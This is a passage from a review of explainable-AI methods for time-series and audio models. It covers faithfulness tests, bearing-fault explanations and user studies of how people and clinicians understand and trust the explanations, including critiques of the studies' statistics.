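Using frequency helped a great deal with engine noise, but using differences worked better for heartbeats. The engine results for time are probably even weaker than they look. Baer and colleagues found that zeros hardly affect predictions for one class in this data set, which is probably why seven of the nine explanation methods changed 51% or 52% of predictions in the time results.

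Rezaei and Liu assume that a sparser explanation "is more interpretable to an end user", but they did not test this on people. LIME's explanations were often very sparse but changed few predictions, so the faithfulness check is necessary. The choice of formula also affects the result. For one signal from a household appliance, Shannon entropy, the usual measure of complexity, favoured frequency, while their own measure favoured time. Neither formula measures whether the reader knows what the one remaining frequency means.

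Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Time is Not Enough*, compared time segments with time-frequency blocks on nine data sets. Removing LIME's top segment lowered the class probability by 0.139 on average, and removing its top block lowered it by 0.146. For KernelSHAP, the drops were 0.131 for the segment and 0.128 for the block. These differences are tiny, but removing a block takes out only some of the frequencies in a segment, so the similar drops modestly favour blocks.

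### Testing maps of machine sounds

Removing frequency bands can also test explanations made by other methods. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, did this with a detector that learns what 14 kinds of machine normally sound like and gives unusual sounds a high anomaly score. They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide. For each band, they calculated the average score in an attribution map, then set the band to zero and measured how much the anomaly score changed. A faithful map should rank the bands in the same order as the changes do. The researchers measured the agreement by Spearman's rank correlation:

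$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two ranks of item *i*. If two rankings of five bands differ only in the order of two neighbours, the sum is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
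| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over several noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are practically tied overall, but Grad-CAM is riskier because for three machines it tended to rank the bands in the wrong order.

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, because the test and the method both remove parts of the spectrogram. Occlusion's lead is therefore weak evidence that it would score highest on a different kind of test. The other methods' low scores are more informative, since they show that a convincing heatmap can highlight bands whose removal hardly affects this detector.

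In another experiment, the researchers retrained the detector, leaving out one band at a time. Without the lowest band, its AUC fell from 73.5% to 63.0% on one group of machines and from 72% to 67.5% on another. Without the highest band, it rose to 76.8% on the first group and fell to 69.0% on the second. Retraining measures how useful a band is for the task, which may differ from how much the original detector used it, because a retrained detector can learn to rely on other bands.

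### Who can read a frequency?

Bands 1,600 Hz wide are far too coarse for diagnosing many machine faults. Take a ball bearing, in which small balls roll between two rings so that a shaft can turn smoothly. If the outer ring has a crack, every passing ball hits it. For *n* balls of diameter *d*, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter *D*, and a shaft turning *f<sub>r</sub>* times a second, the standard formula for the rate of the hits in a simple bearing is

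$$f_{\text{fault}}=\frac n2\,f_r\left(1-\frac dD\right)$$

Suppose a bearing has eight balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle. At 1,500 turns a minute, *f<sub>r</sub>* is 25 Hz and the crack produces 80 hits a second, so an engineer who sees a high score at 80 Hz knows which part to inspect. At 900 turns a minute, the same crack produces 48 hits a second, and a high score at 80 Hz would need another explanation. The engineer therefore needs to know the rotation rate to interpret the score.

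An ordinary frequency band can still be the wrong unit for this fault. The hits repeat at 80 Hz, but each one makes the machine ring at a much higher frequency, where most of the energy is. Engineers therefore examine the spectrum of the envelope, the outline of how the vibration grows and fades. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, use this spectrum for explanations by LIME, Shapley values and two gradient-based methods. They keep the fine oscillation fixed and score the frequencies of the envelope, then calculate what share of the scores falls on the fault frequency and its multiples.

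They compared three networks trained on artificially damaged bearings. On faults that standard envelope analysis can detect, a convolutional network had the largest share, followed by a recurrent network and a plain fully connected one. The networks ranked in the same order on real damage, detecting 96%, 81% and 64% of faults. This suggests that the explanations could help an engineer choose a model, but with only three networks, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. On faults that the standard analysis misses, the shares were low for all three, so the networks probably used other cues, leaving an engineer with no simple rule to check them against.

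Other work on machines also compares explanations with engineering knowledge. *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022) reports a case in which the top-scoring frequency was the shaft's rotation rate, which matched an expert's analysis, but it examined only one random sample per condition. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) tests whether a network is sensitive to the correct fault frequency, using simulated vibrations that contain that frequency and others that contain random ones. The result refers to a named fault, so an engineer doesn't have to identify the fault from a spectrum.

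Lay users usually have no such rule for interpreting a frequency. A designer can sometimes translate it, for example by describing a pulse of 1.2 Hz as 72 beats a minute. Chung and colleagues offer a more general solution. They remove the most important block of time and frequency, convert the rest back into an ordinary signal, and colour the gap between this signal and the original. The user sees how the curve would change without that block and doesn't have to read a spectrogram.

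They showed such plots to 20 graduate students in machine learning, who ranked four methods by how well each captured the essence of a class. Chung and colleagues' own method came first in 46.6% of rankings, LIME and SHAP in 22.9% each, and RISE in 21.6%, with ties allowed. All four used the same kind of block, so the study didn't test whether frequency helps. The researchers also left out two data sets, one of them engine noise, because the important features were too hard to distinguish, though users may need the most help in such cases. The study measured the preferences of people with technical training and didn't ask them to predict what a model would do.

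*XAI4EEG*, which explains seizure detection, also includes a user study in which people assessed its output under time pressure. Its display combines frequency bands with electrode positions and times, so a good result for the whole display wouldn't show that people understood the bands. No published experiment appears to test whether experts or lay people can predict a model's output better from frequency bands than from time segments.

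## Time series: what users make of the explanations

In Jeyakumar and colleagues' comparison, lay people voted on ECG highlights but never had to use them. Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2024) set a harder test in *TSFeatLIME* by asking 160 people to predict how a forecasting model would react to a change in its input. Explanations improved the predictions of people without a computer science background, but people with one did no better than a control group.

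### Scoring lags and averages

A forecasting model predicts the next value of a series, such as next month's furniture sales, from earlier values, which forecasters call lags. TSLIME, an earlier adaptation of LIME, gives each lag a score. Ma and colleagues thought that lags alone might be unclear to users, so TSFeatLIME can also score averages over several months:

1. It splits the series into a moving average, which follows the trend, and the ups and downs that remain.
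2. It swaps blocks of these ups and downs, each five months long in the experiments, and adds the moving average back. Repeating this gives 1,000 realistic copies.
3. It runs the model on every copy and fits LIME's usual weighted linear surrogate, using each copy's lags or averages as the surrogate's inputs.

Every copy keeps the same moving average, so the scores measure how the model reacts to short-term changes around the trend, not what it would predict without the trend.

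For a forecast at time *t*, the lag *k* steps back and the average of *w* values ending there are

$$\text{Lag}_k(t)=y_{t-k},\qquad \text{Rolling}_{k,w}(t)=\frac1w\sum_{i=t-k-w+1}^{t-k}y_i$$

Suppose sales in five months were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. For the sixth month, the first lag is 50 and the average of the latest three months is 40. A third kind of feature, the expanding window, ends with the latest month and covers more and more earlier months. Its average is 45 over two months and 35 over four.

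The averages may be easier to talk about, but they don't let the surrogate represent anything new, because a linear formula that contains all the lags can already represent any average of them. On furniture sales, the average gap between the surrogate's output and the model's was 0.0069 with lags, 0.0064 with rolling averages and 0.0080 with expanding windows. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of feature makes no significant difference to faithfulness, although in their results for Spanish electricity demand the gap grew from 0.0039 with lags to 0.0095 with expanding windows. Weighting the copies by distance reduced the gap in every case. Without weighting, the gap for sales with lags was 0.0241.

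### Which way will the forecast move?

Ma and colleagues recruited the participants online, 80 with a computer science background and 80 without. Everyone saw a line chart of the previous 12 months and the model's forecast for the next month. A typical question asked whether the forecast would go up, stay stable or go down if sales in December 2016 had been higher. Half of each group saw only the chart and forecast. The other half also saw which lags and averages contributed positively or negatively to the forecast. After answering, they could read a written rule that raising a lag with a positive contribution raises the forecast and raising one with a negative contribution lowers it.

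Each person answered eight questions. Ma and colleagues compared the scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs each of the 40 people who had explanations with each of the 40 who didn't and counts who scored higher. Its result, *U*, can be converted into an effect size:

$$r=1-\frac{2U}{n_1n_2}$$

This is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 if everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. The paper gives only *U* and *p*, so the effect sizes below are calculated from them:

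| Background | *U* | *p* | Effect size | Average time without explanations | Average time with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not computer science | 559 | 0.021 | 0.30 | 16.8 minutes | 21.4 minutes |
| Computer science | 794 | 0.958 | 0.01 | 18.1 minutes | 19.9 minutes |

An effect size of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. We would need the average scores to tell how many more questions people with explanations got right.

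Ma and colleagues don't explain why only people without a computer science background benefited. Those with that background may have done well from the chart alone, leaving little room for improvement. The written rule may also have helped mainly those who needed it, since more than half of the people without the background found lags and rolling averages difficult. People without the background spent almost five minutes longer on the study with explanations, compared with less than two for those with it, so some of their gain may come from extra effort.

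The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. A significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, and a rough direct comparison of the two effects gives a *p*-value of about 0.1. The study therefore gives fair evidence that the explanations helped people without a computer science background, and weak evidence that they helped this group more than the other.

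The test also favored the explanations. The sign of a lag's score gives the answer to a question about that lag, so a person can answer by following the written rule, without understanding the model more broadly. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers checked the correct answers by rerunning the forecasting model. If they took the answers from the surrogate's signs, the test measured only whether people could read the display. Either way, it is surprising that the computer scientists gained nothing from the explanations.

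Their opinions did not reflect this. Among people of each background, nearly half of those who had explanations said the explanations increased their confidence in AI systems.

### Saying "I understand"

Asking for a direction avoids expecting people to predict an exact number, which Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) had thought unreasonable. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, they explained forecasts of how many sales a Helsinki consultancy would close each month. They considered having people predict the model's output, but instead asked them whether they understood the forecasts.

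Each unit was one business activity in one month, such as meetings about top clients in November. Sixty people, mostly from a university, judged ten forecasts each. Twenty saw LIME charts, 20 saw SHAP charts and 20 saw only the input figures and the forecast:

| | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers about understanding, out of 200 | 86 | 82 | 7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (0 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.60 | not asked |
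| User experience (0 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.95 |

The groups in the first row answered different questions, which weakens the apparent success of both methods. People with a chart said whether it had helped them understand the forecast, while the control group said whether they understood the forecast. The control group also had very little information, because the company's figures were private and the researchers rescaled them to between 0 and 1. Even with a chart, people said "no" more often than "yes".

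Nobody checked whether the people who said "yes" had understood correctly. For the December 2018 forecast, LIME's top unit was the time sales staff spent in meetings, with a strongly negative score, while SHAP's was November's meetings about top clients, with a positive score. The two methods shared only three of their top five units. The two groups still reported understanding almost equally often across the ten forecasts.

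Among LIME users, 55% said the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions, compared with 31.6% of SHAP users. With about 20 people per group, that is roughly 11 people against 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The group without explanations rated the user experience highest. Saluja and colleagues suggest that this group's version of the study was simpler because there was less to take in. The difference from the SHAP group is probably real, but the difference from the LIME group is small enough to be chance. Yet 95% of the group without explanations said that explanations would make the predictions easier to trust, and almost everyone in Ma and colleagues' control group also wanted explanations.

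### Operators who trusted their usual sensors

Most of these participants had no experience of the forecasting task. The 14 participants in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did. They were control room operators from a mine and a paper pulp producer, and the model predicted a key measurement of the industrial process. A dashboard showed each sensor's curve and how much weight the model gave to each sensor and each past moment. These weights came from inside the model, not from removing parts of the input.

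The researchers combined three kinds of evidence. Operators first described each part of the dashboard aloud and compared the parts. Next, a researcher covered a new forecast with paper, and the operator pointed to where they thought the hidden line would go. Finally, the researchers measured satisfaction with interviews and a questionnaire.

Brorsson and colleagues report the strategies of 13 operators, only four of whom used the explanations to predict the model's forecast. The other nine read the sensors they normally rely on at work. This strategy works whenever the model is accurate, so the researchers recommend balancing correct and incorrect forecasts, as Hase and Bansal did.

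Hiding the forecast still helped reveal faults in the display. All eight mine operators had trouble finding the information they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally use. Asking them only to rate the dashboard might not have exposed this problem. But every operator had the explanations, and the paper reports no prediction scores, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

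### Learning from whole examples

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues used whole series instead of scores as explanations. The 65 participants, who were informatics students and researchers, learned how three models classified 24-hour records: Italian power demand as winter or summer, and pedestrian counts and car charging as weekday or weekend.

One group saw six typical examples. Another also saw a counterfactual for each, a slightly altered version that the model put in the other class. The third could also edit any point of a curve and watch the model's answer and confidence change. Everyone then guessed the model's answers for ten new records per data set. The table gives the share of correct guesses:

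| What people saw in training | Power demand | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Examples and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Examples, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so people learned something, but the additional tools did not help. The overall differences are small compared with the variation between people, so the tools may not have done any harm either. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that non-experts may be unable to use the extra information. They also suggest a rough rule learned from a few examples may work most of the time, and that people who experiment with the model discover exceptions and abandon the rule. All three groups spent around 16 minutes in total, so those who could edit curves had less time for everything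 else.

People did best on the pedestrian data, where several of them could explain that a sharp dip at the start distinguishes one class from the other. The car-charging model was right only 57% of the time, so its answers may not have followed a pattern that people could learn.

The study had no group without examples, and two later studies also measured performance without such a control group. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, built a forecasting model that combines typical daily curves, such as a holiday pattern and a summer pattern. They showed 24 people forecasts and explanations from this model and two others, then asked about the inputs, for example which season a forecast was for. People answered 77% of the questions correctly with the typical curves, 64% with a model that displays attention and 62% with one that splits a forecast into parts. But people may be able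 to recognise a summer day from a high afternoon peak in the forecast alone, so measuring how much the explanations added would require a group that saw only the forecasts.

*INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) chooses examples that show important events, such as a steep trend or a sudden change, and that differ from one another. In a test, 103 science and engineering students saw six charts of stock prices with a model's predictions, then tried to recognise the same model's predictions among three options. They were right 77% of the time with these examples and 68% with examples from an older method, while guessing would give 33%. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

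The same researchers interviewed three intensive care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. From the examples, the clinicians could describe the model's general behaviour, and one correctly noticed that it relied heavily on the last three values. But they found individual forecasts hard to understand and wanted feature importance or a heatmap for those. Examples may therefore be better suited to explaining general behaviour, and attribution scores to explaining individual forecasts, though three people are too few to establish this.

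### What doctors say about heatmaps

Most other evidence from clinicians is also opinion. In interviews for *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (2022), heatmaps were the most popular explanation among all kinds of users, although some users worried that doctors would leave the work to the AI. A review, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that clinicians find such displays "somewhat helpful" as reassurance, but that the displays rarely change how clinicians treat a patient.

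Few studies involve clinicians. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a survey of explanation methods in cardiology in which 11% of studies consulted clinicians and 43% did not assess the quality of their explanations. *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022) describes a trial of LIME and SHAP with people who read ECGs professionally or for research, but only three took part.

### Turning scores into rules and sentences

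A written explanation could help people who struggle with heatmaps. In a master's thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) scored each moment of each sensor in recordings of physical activity, then turned the scores into text both with fixed, rule-based templates and with a language model. Both experts and non-experts preferred the language model's text and rated it clearer and more helpful. Most people found text with a chart the most helpful.

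These are ratings, and the more fluent text was also riskier, because the language model sometimes added claims based on its general knowledge of sensors instead of the scores. Pourghasem reduced this by giving the model only the most influential moments and strict instructions. A template can't add such claims, so its stiff sentences may be safer when nobody will check the text against the scores.

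*From XAI to Stories* (2026) instructs a language model to explain a forecast to a lay person in at most six bullet points, including how much confidence the forecast deserves. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) has a language model write as an intensive care doctor explaining a patient's risk of death. The language model receives the top-scoring measurements, such as creatinine at hour 18, but also the patient's full table of values, so it could write a convincing medical explanation that doesn't reflect how the risk model made its prediction.

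A second language model then compares the explanations. For two of the qualities, clinical usefulness and reasoning in medical concepts, it receives the patient's data but not the name of the method that produced each text. This prevents favouritism, but neither rating measures faithfulness, and no doctor or patient took part in the comparison.

An experiment with doctors shows why fluent text needs checking. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to diagnose 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI. The AI gave a suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time, and a written explanation. A cardiologist had secretly written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. The experiment tested how doctors respond to written explanations, but not whether attribution scores produce good ones.

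The doctors could see the ECG throughout, yet they rated the wrong explanations only slightly lower than the correct ones, and the difference was not significant. Doctors who rated the explanations highly also trusted the AI more at the end (correlation 0.71) and changed their diagnoses more often after seeing its output. Many of those changes were improvements, but Cabitza and colleagues could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggested diagnoses. Residents, who have less experience to help them spot a mistake, rated the explanations higher than specialists did.
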